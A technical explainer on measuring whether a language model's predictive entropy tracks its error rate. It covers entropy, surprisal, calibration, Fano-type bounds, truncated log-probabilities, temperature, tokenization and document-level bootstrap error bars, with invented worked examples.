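# Does a language model's predictive entropy track its error rate? Measuring calibration by binning tokens, and where the measure misleads

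## What entropy, error and calibration mean for a predicted token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Predictive entropy is a single number that measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is close to zero when one candidate has nearly all the probability, and it grows as more candidates share it. Low entropy looks like certainty, so it can be read as a sign that the model is right, and high entropy as a warning. We can test that reading for a particular model and kind of text by comparing the entropy of many predictions with how often they are wrong. Most of the confusion about the results comes from mixing up the definitions this measurement relies on.

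### From scores to entropy

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically hundreds of thousands according to *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. These probabilities are the next-token distribution.

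In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show the step with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model's confidence is the probability of the most likely token, here 0.44. We judge the prediction against an existing text, called the reference text, whose next token counts as the right answer. If that text continues with anything other than "all", the model has made a top-1 error.

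Surprisal is a finer measure than top-1 error, which is only a yes or a no. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and every halving of the probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 0.5 has 1 bit, and one with probability 0.001 has about 10. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, gives the example of "The capital of France is", where "Tokyo" would have a much higher surprisal than "Paris", and adds that the term is used in its information-theoretic sense and does not attribute feelings to the model. The average surprisal over the actual tokens of a text is the log loss. Developers train language models by adjusting them to minimize it.

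Entropy is an average of surprisals too, but over the candidates and not over what actually came:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is the sum, over every token in the vocabulary, of the token's surprisal multiplied by its probability. For the four words after "So long and thanks for", the terms are 0.52, 0.53, 0.41 and 0.29, which add up to 1.75 bits. Four equally likely words would give 2 bits, the maximum for four words, and a single word with probability 1 would give 0. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. Entropy is useful in practice because its formula doesn't include the token that actually came next, so one can compute it without knowing the right answer. Error, log loss and the surprisal of the actual token all require that answer.

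A word on units, because they cause real mistakes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Machine-learning software mostly uses natural logarithms, and papers often print "log" and leave the base to the reader. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, are a case in point. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, work through problems from a mathematics competition and recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens of its output. Just over half of the values lay below 0.01, and only a fifth lay above 0.672. Their formula names no base. If the logarithm is natural, as seems likely, 0.672 nats is 0.97 bits, slightly less than the entropy of a fair coin toss, so at four positions in five the distribution was narrower than a coin toss. That is worth knowing before one designs any test, since most of the data will sit crowded together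 near zero. (The model wrote this text itself, so there was no reference text and the figures carry no information about error.)

Wang and colleagues also point out that entropy is a property of the distribution at a position, not of the token that appears there. The same word can appear twice on a page, once where almost no other word would fit and once where fifty others would.

### One sentence, worked through

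The table below shows invented distributions that a model might produce for the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", starting after "The". Tokens not in the table get zero probability to keep the arithmetic short, although softmax never quite produces zero. The sentence is the reference text, so the model predicts each token from the true words before it, whatever it predicted earlier. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing when they describe training.

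| Actual token | Next-token distribution | Entropy (bits) | Confidence | Top-1 error | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | first 0.30, company 0.25, man 0.20, capital 0.15, city 0.10 | 2.23 | 0.30 | yes | 2.74 |
| of | of 0.80, city 0.15, is 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.80 | no | 0.32 |
| Australia | France 0.40, the 0.30, Australia 0.20, Japan 0.10 | 1.85 | 0.40 | yes | 2.32 |
| is | is 0.90, was 0.05, has 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.90 | no | 0.15 |
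| Canberra | Sydney 0.95, Canberra 0.04, Melbourne 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.95 | yes | 4.64 |
| full stop | full stop 0.85, comma 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.85 | no | 0.23 |

The model misses three tokens out of six, an error rate of 50%. The surprisals add up to 10.41 bits, so the log loss is 1.74 bits per token, or 1.20 nats.

In five of the six rows, the model is wrong where the entropy is about 2 bits and right where it is below 1 bit, as one would hope. The exception is "Canberra", where the model puts 0.95 on "Sydney". This position has the lowest entropy in the sentence and the highest surprisal. You can't detect the mistake from the distribution alone, since a well-founded 0.95 would look the same. Someone checking the tokens from highest entropy to lowest would reach this mistake last.

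Entropy is the surprisal to expect if the model's probabilities are right. Over the six positions, entropy averages 1.08 bits, while log loss averages 1.74 bits. The confident miss in the "Canberra" row accounts for all of the excess loss, since without that row entropy averages 1.23 bits and log loss 1.15.

Top-1 error measures only whether the model's most probable token matches the reference text, not whether it is factually correct. In the table, the model favours "France" where the text has "Australia". This counts as an error, even though plenty of good sentences begin "The capital of France". Predicting "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is factually wrong, but it adds the same amount to the error count. If the writer of the reference text had mistakenly written "Sydney" too, the model's prediction would have counted as correct.

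### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: out of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, one expects 80 to be correct. As a formula, for every value c between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

The vertical bar means "given that". We take all the positions where the confidence was c and compare c with the share of them where the most likely token was the actual one. If the share is smaller than c, the model is overconfident at that level, and if it is larger, the model is underconfident.

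Calibration is defined only for a collection of predictions, so the wrong "Sydney" prediction is not miscalibrated by itself. A perfectly calibrated model misses 50 out of every 1,000 predictions that it makes with confidence 0.95, and this may have been one of the 50. The six predictions in the whole sentence are also too few to show that the model is overconfident. Their confidences average 0.70, which implies 1.8 misses, and there were three. But if every confidence in the table were exactly right and the misses were independent, three or more misses would still occur about 21% of the time.

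Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same c. More data helps, but Guo and colleagues note that no finite sample is enough to compute the probability in the formula. In practice, people group predictions of similar confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy. This average is called the expected calibration error, or ECE.

Calibration depends on the text as well as the model, because the probability in the formula is taken over some body of text. The same model may be well calibrated on news reports and poorly calibrated on chemistry exams. The formula also uses only the most likely token. Liu and colleagues object to this for language models, because a program that generates text draws from the whole distribution, so the probability of every token matters. They propose a broader test, in which any token that gets probability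 q should turn out to be the actual one a fraction q of the time. Their objection has some force for entropy too, because entropy depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens, and the model can get that wrong even when its probability for the top token is right.

The main reason to expect a language model to be calibrated is that it is trained to minimise log loss, which is the average surprisal of the correct token. Suppose that only two tokens are possible at a certain kind of position, and that the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 when the favourite is right just 60% of the time. The average surprisal there is 1.003 bits, and it would fall to 0.971 bits if the model gave 0.6 instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds on this kind of argument, reasoning that training should remove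 miscalibration that is so easy to correct. The paper also reports strong evidence that base models, which have been trained only to predict text, are typically calibrated on the next token. Calibration is therefore a reasonable starting guess for a base model, but it still has to be measured.

### Two questions that get confused

People who ask whether entropy "tracks" error may be asking either of these:

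- Does the error rate rise as entropy rises?
- Is the error rate as large as the model's own probabilities imply?

A model's error rate can rise with entropy even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose 1,000 low-entropy tokens have an average confidence of 0.98, and 1,000 high-entropy tokens have an average confidence of 0.60. These probabilities imply 20 errors in the low-entropy group and 400 in the high-entropy group. If the model actually makes 100 and 550 errors, error still rises with entropy, and a chart of the two groups would look reassuring. But in the low-entropy group, where users are least likely to check, the model is wrong five times as often as its probabilities imply.

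The implied numbers of errors are 1 minus the confidence, times the number of tokens. Entropy is not an error rate, and 0.32 bits does not mean a 32% chance of a miss, so checking whether the error is the right size requires recording the confidence along with the entropy. The confidence can also change while the errors stay the same. Jurafsky and Martin divide the four scores from the "So long and thanks for" example by 0.5 before applying softmax, which is called changing the temperature. This raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. "All" is still the most likely word, so the model is wrong exactly as often as before, and at most one of the two probabilities can match how often it is right.

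Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, find the same split in research on language model uncertainty. Many methods produce a score that only needs to correlate with correctness, while others try to estimate the probability of being correct. Mbacke and colleagues prefer the probability, arguing that it can do everything the score can and can also be used to calculate expected losses. They seem right, provided the probability is calibrated.

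If a system's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong, the system can abstain or hand the case to a person. Guo and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing disease that should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low, and a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle. Such decisions usually concern whole answers, so a token-level measurement applies directly only where one token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice test. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", and it is unclear how to turn the token probabilities of such answers into a confidence in the meaning they share.

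Where the measurement does carry over, some uses need only the order of the outputs by entropy, while others need the error rate itself. An editor with time to check 50 outputs out of 1,000 needs only the order, to pick the 50 with the highest entropy. A hospital that wants to know when a case can go through without a doctor needs the error rate. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should refer every case whose chance of error is above 5%. Suppose the invented low-entropy group above consists of 1,000 such one-token answers. Their stated error is 2%, so the system lets them all through. Their actual error is 10%, so this is twice as bad as sending every case to a doctor.

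## Work out how much error a given entropy allows

For a calibrated model, the chance of a miss at a position is 1 minus the confidence there, which we can call the implied error. Entropy limits the implied error to a range rather than a single value, because many distributions have the same entropy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an average entropy of 2 bits is compatible with an implied error from about 9% to 75%, and an average of 0.1 bits with one from about 0.4% to 5%. The upper limits matter more in practice, because a model that is wrong more often than the upper limit for its entropy must be overconfident.

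### The upper limit

The simplest upper limit is half the entropy in bits:

1 − max p ≤ H/2

The implied error is 1 − max p, where max p is the model's confidence, and it is at most half the entropy in bits. A distribution with 0.4 bits of entropy therefore has an implied error of at most 20%. If the software reports entropy in nats, the limit is 0.72 times the entropy. Halving the nats instead gives a limit that is too low, which can make a calibrated model look overconfident.

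Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, gave a short proof. It starts with only two candidates. If the less likely one has probability e, the entropy is

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

This function is the binary entropy, h(e). It is concave and rises from 0 at e = 0 to 1 bit at e = ½, so its graph lies on or above the straight line between those two points. Over that range, h(e) is therefore at least 2e, and e is at most half of h(e).

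A choice among more than two candidates can be split into two-way choices. In the Australia sentence, the model gave 0.80 to "of", 0.15 to "city" and 0.05 to "is". We first ask whether the next token is "is" or one of the other two. This question has an error of 0.05 and an entropy of 0.286 bits. In the remaining 95% of cases, we ask whether it is "of" or "city", with an error of 0.158 and an entropy of 0.629 bits. The total error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20, and the total entropy is 0.286 + 0.95 × 0.629 = 0.884 bits. Each question has only two answers, so its error is at most half its entropy. The total error is therefore at most half the total entropy. The same argument applies to longer lists of candidates, which need more questions.

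Half the entropy is a poor limit above 1 bit. At 2 bits it permits an error of 100%, which is no limit at all. Kovalevsky found a sharper one, and so, later and separately, did Tebbe and Dwyer and then Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations between entropy and error probability*. It comes from looking at flat distributions, in which k tokens are equally likely. Such a distribution has an entropy of log₂ k bits and an implied error of 1 − 1/k. That gives the points 0 bits and 0%, 1 bit and 50%, 1.58 bits and 67%, 2 bits and 75%, and so on. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives the sharper limit. For an entropy between log₂ k and log₂(k+1),

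1 − max p ≤ 1 − 1/k + (H − log₂ k) / (k(k+1) log₂((k+1)/k))

*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) states the same slopes for the best possible next-token predictor. Up to 1 bit, k = 1 and the formula reduces to H/2. At 1.5 bits, the formula gives an error rate of 64%, whereas H/2 would give 75%.

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) shows why the flat distributions are the extreme cases by cutting a distribution into flat pieces. The probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 come from mixing three situations: 65% of the time "of" is certain, 20% of the time "of" and "city" are equally likely, and 15% of the time all three words are equally likely. The error of the mixture is 0.20 × ½ + 0.15 × ⅔ = 0.20, the same as the original distribution's. But the pieces have an average entropy of only 0.44 bits, about half of the original 0.884, because someone who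 knows which situation applies has less left to guess. So for any distribution there is a mixture of flat ones with the same error and no more entropy. No mixture of the flat points can lie above the line that joins them, so no distribution can either. Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik (2018) use the same method in their proof in *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information*.

### The lower limit

Fano's inequality limits the entropy from above, and so the implied error from below. With e for the implied error and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary,

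H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(V − 1)

We can again see this as two questions. Whether the most likely token is right contributes h(e) bits. With probability e it is wrong, and choosing among the other V − 1 tokens then adds at most log₂(V − 1) bits. That is 16.6 bits for V = 100,000, roughly the size of GPT-4's vocabulary according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026). There is no neat formula for e, but a computer can find it by trial and error. At e = 0.0935, for instance, the right-hand side is 0.448 + 1.553 = 2.00 bits.

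| Average entropy (bits) | Lowest implied error | Highest implied error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 25% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 50% |
| 2 | 9.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 93.8% |

Vocabulary size doesn't affect the highest implied error at a given entropy, and it changes the lowest only a little. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. At 2 bits, the lowest implied error is 10.2% for the smaller vocabulary and 8.9% for the larger.

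Real models are unlikely to come near the lowest values. To reach 9.3% at 2 bits, a model would need to have the same confidence at every position and divide the remaining probability evenly among the other 99,999 tokens, including fragments of Chinese words and computer code. In a related use of Fano's inequality, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) attributes one part of the slack to error rates that vary and the other to wrong answers that are not equally likely. A language model normally gives most of the remaining probability to a few plausible alternatives and almost none to the rest. In the invented distribution for the word after "The", five words shared all the probability. Its entropy was 2.23 bits, which allows an implied error between about 10% and 79%, and the implied error was 70%.

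Shannon's experiment shows how wide the range is on real text. Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English, so he worked from errors to entropy. A person who knew the previous 100 letters chose from 26 letters and the space, and guessed the next character on the first try 80 times out of 100. The 20% error rate alone would put the entropy between 0.4 and 1.7 bits per character. Shannon narrowed this to between 0.6 and 1.3 bits by also counting how many guesses the person needed in the other cases, but the top of the range was still about twice the bottom. The lower figures hold only for an ideal guesser, though Shannon thought the lower bound was loose enough to more than offset the person's mistakes.

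### Higher entropy can go with less error

The ranges in the table overlap so much that a calibrated model can be right more often where its entropy is higher. Compare two distributions:

- Two tokens have probability 0.5 each. The entropy is 1 bit and the implied error is 50%.
- One token has probability 0.9, and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 0.469 + 0.1 × log₂ 1,000 = 1.47 bits and the implied error is 10%.

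The second distribution has almost half a bit more entropy but a fifth of the error. The extra entropy comes from the long tail of 1,000 tokens, which each have a probability of only 0.0001 but together contribute more than a bit. The top-1 error depends only on the top token's probability of 0.9.

The error rate can therefore fall as entropy rises even if the model is well calibrated. The text may contain many near-even choices between two words, at around 1 bit, and many predictions with slightly higher entropy where one token is very likely and the remaining probability is spread over many others. By Fano's inequality with e = ½, a calibrated model must be wrong at least half the time only once entropy reaches 9.3 bits, the entropy of an even choice among about 630 tokens.

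### A test for overconfidence

We can use the upper limit to test a model by averaging it over a bin, a group of tokens with similar entropy, such as each tenth of the data in the ten-bin example further on. The implied error at every position is at most half the entropy, so the average implied error in the bin is at most half the average entropy. If the model's actual error rate in the bin is higher than half the average entropy, it is also higher than the average implied error, and the model is overconfident there. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how the text was produced.

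The sharper limit and Fano's inequality also hold for averages, because the sharper limit is concave in entropy and Fano's lower limit on error is convex. Hledík and colleagues make this point for the sharper limit, and Sason and Verdú (2017) make it for Fano's inequality in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*. The sharper limit is therefore the better one to use above 1 bit, since the limit of half the entropy already allows an error rate of 100% at 2 bits. Fano's inequality can be used to detect underconfidence. If a bin averages 2 bits and the model is wrong only 5% of the time, the model is underconfident there.

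Not every limit on a single token's error applies to a bin's average, though. A token with 0.1 bits of entropy can have an implied error of at most 1.3%, the solution of h(e) = 0.1, but a bin that averages 0.1 bits can have an average implied error of up to 5%. For example, if the model is certain about 900 tokens and split evenly between two candidates on another 100, the average entropy is 0.1 bits, and a calibrated model should make about 50 errors in the 1,000. Applying the 1.3% limit to this bin would make the calibrated model look overconfident.

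A model can pass this test and still be overconfident. In the earlier example, the model made 100 errors on 1,000 low-entropy tokens where its probabilities implied 20. If the average entropy of those tokens is 0.15 bits, the limit is half of that, or 7.5%, and the model fails because its actual error rate is 10%. But if the model had the same confidences and made the same errors while spreading the leftover probability over more alternative tokens, the average entropy could be 0.25 bits. The limit would then be 12.5%, and the model would pass despite being just as overconfident.

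If the confidences were recorded, it is therefore better to compare them with the error rate directly. The half-entropy test is for when they are missing, such as when a published chart shows only entropy and error.

Using the bin's upper edge makes the test stricter. Hellman and Raviv considered a two-class classifier that gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold t. For the answers it does give, the factor ½ shrinks to (1 − t)/h(1 − t), which is 0.21 for a threshold of 0.9. The same holds for a whole vocabulary, because splitting the remaining probability among more tokens only adds entropy. If no token in a bin has more than 0.1 bits of entropy, every confidence is at least 0.987 and the factor is 0.13. If the bin's average is 0.05 bits, its implied error is then at most 0.65%, compared with 2.5% under the plain test.

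These limits apply to true error rates, which a sample only estimates. In the example with 0.15 bits, the limit corresponds to 75 errors in 1,000 tokens, and the model made 100. If misses are independent, the standard error at the limit is about 8.3 errors, so the excess of 25 is three standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. But tokens from one document are not independent. A model that gets a character's name wrong may get it wrong on every page. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within each group of related items. If the 1,000 tokens come from 50 documents, with 20 from each, and misses within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows to about 14 errors and the excess is only 1.8 standard errors.

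Bins with very low entropy are also hard to test because they contain so few errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and the approximation can fail even in a bin of 1,000 tokens if only a handful are errors. At an average of 0.01 bits, the limit is 5 errors in 1,000. If the error rate is exactly 0.5%, about 3% of samples of that size will contain ten or more errors, but the simple normal approximation gives about 1%. An exact binomial calculation avoids this mistake, but the test still needs more tokens, preferably from more documents, to be sensitive.

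## Choose the text, define an error and record the entropy

Whether a model appears well calibrated can depend on the text, the definition of an error, and how much of the vocabulary the entropy calculation includes. These choices come before binning, and correcting a bad one usually means running the model again.

### The text

The reference text should be new to the model. If a passage such as a software licence or a famous speech occurs hundreds of times in the training text, the model may have learned it word for word. It then predicts the passage correctly with entropy close to zero, which is little evidence of how accurate its low-entropy predictions are on other text. Suppose a low-entropy bin holds 1,000 tokens, 300 of them from memorised passages with no errors, and the model misses 5% of the other 700. The bin contains 35 errors, a rate of 3.5%, but the rate on new text will be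 5%.

The usual way to avoid memorised text is to use text written after the training data ends, or private text that never appeared online. New pages can quote old ones, so it also helps to search the training data for long exact matches if the developer has published it. Recent text also contains new names and events, which can make it harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Lawyers who want to use a model on old case files would learn more from testing it on unpublished old files than on this week's news.

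Results also differ between kinds of text. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2024), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, tested GPT-2 small on three English collections. The ECE was 1.4% on newspaper editorials, 1.8% on passages from the Brown corpus and 2.5% on a set of ten stories. With so few stories, some of the difference may be due to chance.

Pooling several domains can hide errors that cancel. If the model's confidence in some bin is 0.95, but it is right 98% of the time on news and 92% of the time on chemistry, an equal mixture gives 95% accuracy. The model then looks perfectly calibrated, although it is underconfident on news and overconfident on chemistry. It is better to measure each domain separately and pool afterwards, if at all. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured domains separately to study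 a different question, how regularly log loss falls as models grow. For the GPT-2 family, a power law explained 99% of the variation on web pages but 7% on computer code, so testing only web pages would have led to the wrong conclusion about code.

### What counts as an error

Top-1 error is the natural default because we can compare it with the implied error. It suits programs that always take the most likely token.

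Many programs draw a token at random from the distribution instead, and then the relevant error is a mismatch between the drawn token and the actual one. Liu and colleagues base their Full-ECE measure on this definition. Nobody has to draw anything to compute it, since the chance of a mismatch is 1 minus the probability of the actual token. The rate that the model implies is 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the vocabulary. For the distribution 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 from the Australia sentence, this is 33.5%, compared with 20% for top-1 error. Two people could therefore report quite different error rates for the same calibrated model and both be right. (The half-entropy limit holds for either definition.)

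The third option is the rank of the actual token. Yan and colleagues define the rank-based error as the number of tokens that the model scores above the true one, so a correct top-1 prediction has an error of 0. They prefer rank to probability because the common ways of adjusting a distribution before sampling, such as changing the temperature, leave the order of the tokens alone. Rank also separates a near miss from a bad one, which top-1 error cannot do. But it works poorly for confident mistakes, as the three misses in the Australia sentence show:

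| Actual token | Chance that a drawn token misses | Tokens ranked above it | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 85% | 3 | 2.74 |
| Australia | 80% | 2 | 2.32 |
| Canberra | 96% | 1 | 4.64 |

"Canberra" is the mildest of the three misses by rank, since only "Sydney" is above it, but by far the worst by surprisal. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) corrects the rank by comparing it with the rank expected under the model's own probabilities. Counting the top token as rank 1, the expected rank at "Canberra" is 0.95 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.06, and the actual rank is 2. At "capital" the expected rank is 2.5 and the actual rank is 4. On the paper's logarithmic scale, "Canberra" becomes the worst of the three misses.

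Top-1 error is the best main measure for a test of calibration. Storing surprisal and rank as well keeps the other definitions of error available. None of these measures distinguishes a mistake from a harmless synonym, such as "basically" for "essentially", an example from Yu and colleagues.

### The whole vocabulary or the top 20

Entropy is best computed from the whole vocabulary, which is possible when running the model on one's own hardware but rarely through a commercial interface. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns log-probabilities for the model's own output and a few of the most likely alternatives. Scoring a reference text, however, requires probabilities for words the model did not write. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide to a model the company has since replaced, log-probabilities are available only when reasoning is switched off.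 The open-source program vLLM can score a supplied text token by token, as vLLM's *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* explains.

Where an interface does return probabilities, the usual maximum is the 20 most likely tokens. Suppose these add up to 99% and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. The unseen 1% contributes to the entropy too, and how much depends on how the model divides it:

- If a single unseen token holds all of it, the missing part is −0.01 × log₂ 0.01 = 0.07 bits.
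- If the other 199,980 tokens share it equally, each has a probability of 0.00000005, and the missing part is 0.01 × 24.25 = 0.24 bits.

*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) adds the first of these amounts to the visible entropy to get a lower limit on the true entropy. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) uses the equal split to get an upper limit. We can often raise the lower limit, because no unseen token can be more likely than the twentieth token. If the twentieth has a probability of 0.0002, at least 50 tokens must share the unseen 1%, and the missing entropy is at least 0.12 bits.

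An uncertainty of this size hardly matters at a position with 3 bits of entropy, but in a low-entropy bin it can exceed the sum of the visible terms. If the top token has probability 0.99 and the other tokens share the rest equally, the visible terms add up to 0.014 bits, so the half-entropy limit would allow an error rate of 0.7%. A calibrated model is wrong 1% of the time here and would fail the test, although the full entropy is 0.26 bits, which allows an error rate of almost 13%.

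Rescaling the 20 probabilities to add up to 1 makes the problem worse because the confidence in this example becomes practically 1 and the entropy practically 0. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, found a similar problem in training, where developers often teach a small model from the rescaled top probabilities of a large one. They show that rescaling hides the missing probability from the training objective without controlling it.

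Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, and concluded that entropy computed from those tokens closely approximates the full value. That seems too generous at the lower end, because with 5% of the probability unseen and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the entropy at a position is missing between 0.2 and 1.1 bits. Averages also hide variation between positions. In a small test with 140 open-ended completions, Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, found that about one token in five had more than 1% of its probability outside the top 20. Longer lists can still omit more than 1%. For Llama 3.1 8B, Khanbayov and Kurban measured an average of 2.2% outside the top 256. Outside the top 1,024, the median was about 0.05% for two Qwen3 models but 1.2% for Gemma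 3 4B.

Calculating entropy from only the most probable candidates changes the ranking of tokens by entropy much less than it changes the entropy values. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) compared entropy from the top 10 candidates with entropy from the whole vocabulary on mathematics, reasoning and code, and found a Spearman rank correlation of 0.9999, where 1 means identical order. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) used entropy to separate right answers from wrong ones. Switching from the top 20 candidates to the full vocabulary typically changed its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by about 0.002. Both papers used text that the models had written themselves, where the probability is often more concentrated than on someone else's prose, so the result may not fully apply to a reference text.

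Truncated probabilities are therefore good enough for deciding which tokens to check first, but not for judging whether the error rate in a low-entropy bin is the right size. Multiple-choice tests are an exception, because a few answer letters hold nearly all the probability. Sneiderman found the same calibration error there with 5 tokens as with 99,000. In other cases, one can repeat the analysis with a much longer list to see whether the results change. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) went from 100 tokens to 5,000 and reached the same conclusions. If an interface returns at most 20 tokens, one can run the analysis with the lower limit on each entropy, run it again with the upper limit, and trust only the conclusions that hold in both.

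### Temperature and split words

Entropy should come from the model's unmodified distribution, at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature in the "So long and thanks for" example lowers the entropy from 1.75 to 1.34 bits without changing the errors. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg found that GPT-2 small's probabilities best predicted how long people take to read each word of the newspaper editorials at a temperature of 2.75. That temperature raised the ECE from 1.4% to 28.7% without changing which predictions were right.

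Changing the temperature can also move tokens from one bin to another. In the earlier comparison, the even choice between two tokens has 1 bit of entropy, and the distribution with a 0.9 favourite and 1,000 rare alternatives has 1.47 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the even choice still has 1 bit, but the other distribution falls below 0.001 bits because the rare alternatives lose almost all their probability. According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from before any temperature or penalty is applied. Other software is worth checking, for instance by requesting the same text at two temperatures and comparing the log-probabilities.

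Splitting words into tokens causes a different problem, because the entropy of a word's first token can be lower than the entropy of the whole word. Suppose a model splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and "Canada" into "Can" and "ada". It gives probability 0.9 to "Can" and 0.1 to "Sydney", so the entropy of the first token is 0.47 bits. If "berra" and "ada" are equally likely after "Can", the second token adds 0.9 × 1 bit, and the entropy of the word is 1.37 bits. The first token's entropy never exceeds the word's, and the two are equal only when the first token determines the word.

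*How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025) estimated word entropy by having GPT-2 small generate 512 possible next words at each position and averaging their surprisals. The relative gap between first-token entropy and this estimate was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, so first-token entropy also distorts comparisons between kinds of words. The method took about 30 seconds per sentence and 350 GB of memory, which is too much for a million tokens.

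Token entropy is the right quantity for a question about tokens, as long as the result isn't presented as one about words. But a tokenizer that cuts words into many pieces adds many easy predictions to the low-entropy bins, because the later pieces of a word can be nearly certain, as "ra" is after "Can" and "ber". Two models with different tokenizers can therefore have different error rates per token even if they predict the text equally well. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) avoids token-level calibration for this reason and compares models on whole words.

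### What to store for each token

The following fields are enough for every analysis in the sections that follow on a reference text:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Entropy in bits | Sorting tokens into bins |
| Confidence | The error rate that the model implies |
| Surprisal of the actual token | Log loss, and the error of a drawn token |
| Rank of the actual token | Top-1 error (any rank but 1), and near misses |
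| Token type | Separating word beginnings from word endings, punctuation, numbers and code |
| Document, and position in it | Error bars, and a check on tokens with little text before them |
| Unseen probability | Limits on the entropy, if the list was cut off |

Token types have to be broad. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the vocabulary never occurred and another 41% occurred at most ten times, far too few to estimate an error rate for each token. The numbers also need more precision than bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Just below 1, bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a confidence of 0.999 rounds to exactly 1. In 32-bit format, the whole table takes about 30 megabytes for a million tokens.

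Saving the full distributions as well would take about 300 gigabytes for a model like Qwen3-8B. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend storing the final hidden state, the list of internal numbers that a language model multiplies by a fixed matrix to calculate its scores. This takes less space, at 8,192 bytes per token for Qwen3-8B, or about 8 gigabytes per million tokens. Anyone with the matrix can then recover the whole distribution and its exact entropy. This works only for models whose weights are available.

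### Resample documents, not tokens

Because errors cluster within documents, error bars calculated as if tokens were independent are too narrow. We can avoid this with a bootstrap that resamples whole documents. From a collection of 200 documents, for example, we draw 200 at random with replacement, keep all the tokens of each drawn document, and repeat the entire analysis, including the sorting into bins. We do this a few thousand times and use the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the error bar. The same procedure works for an error rate, an ECE or a rank correlation, but it doesn't remove a measure's small-sample bias.

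Suppose a low-entropy bin holds 1,000 tokens, 100 from each of ten documents. Nine documents have 2 errors each, and the tenth, which keeps repeating the name of an obscure chemical, has 32. The error rate is 5%, and the usual formula for independent tokens gives a 95% interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. Resampling whole documents gives a wider interval, from 2% to 11%, because the tenth document is absent from 35% of the rounds, which then have an error rate of 2%, and sometimes appears three times, which gives 11%. Even this interval is rough, because ten documents are too few to estimate how common such difficult texts are.

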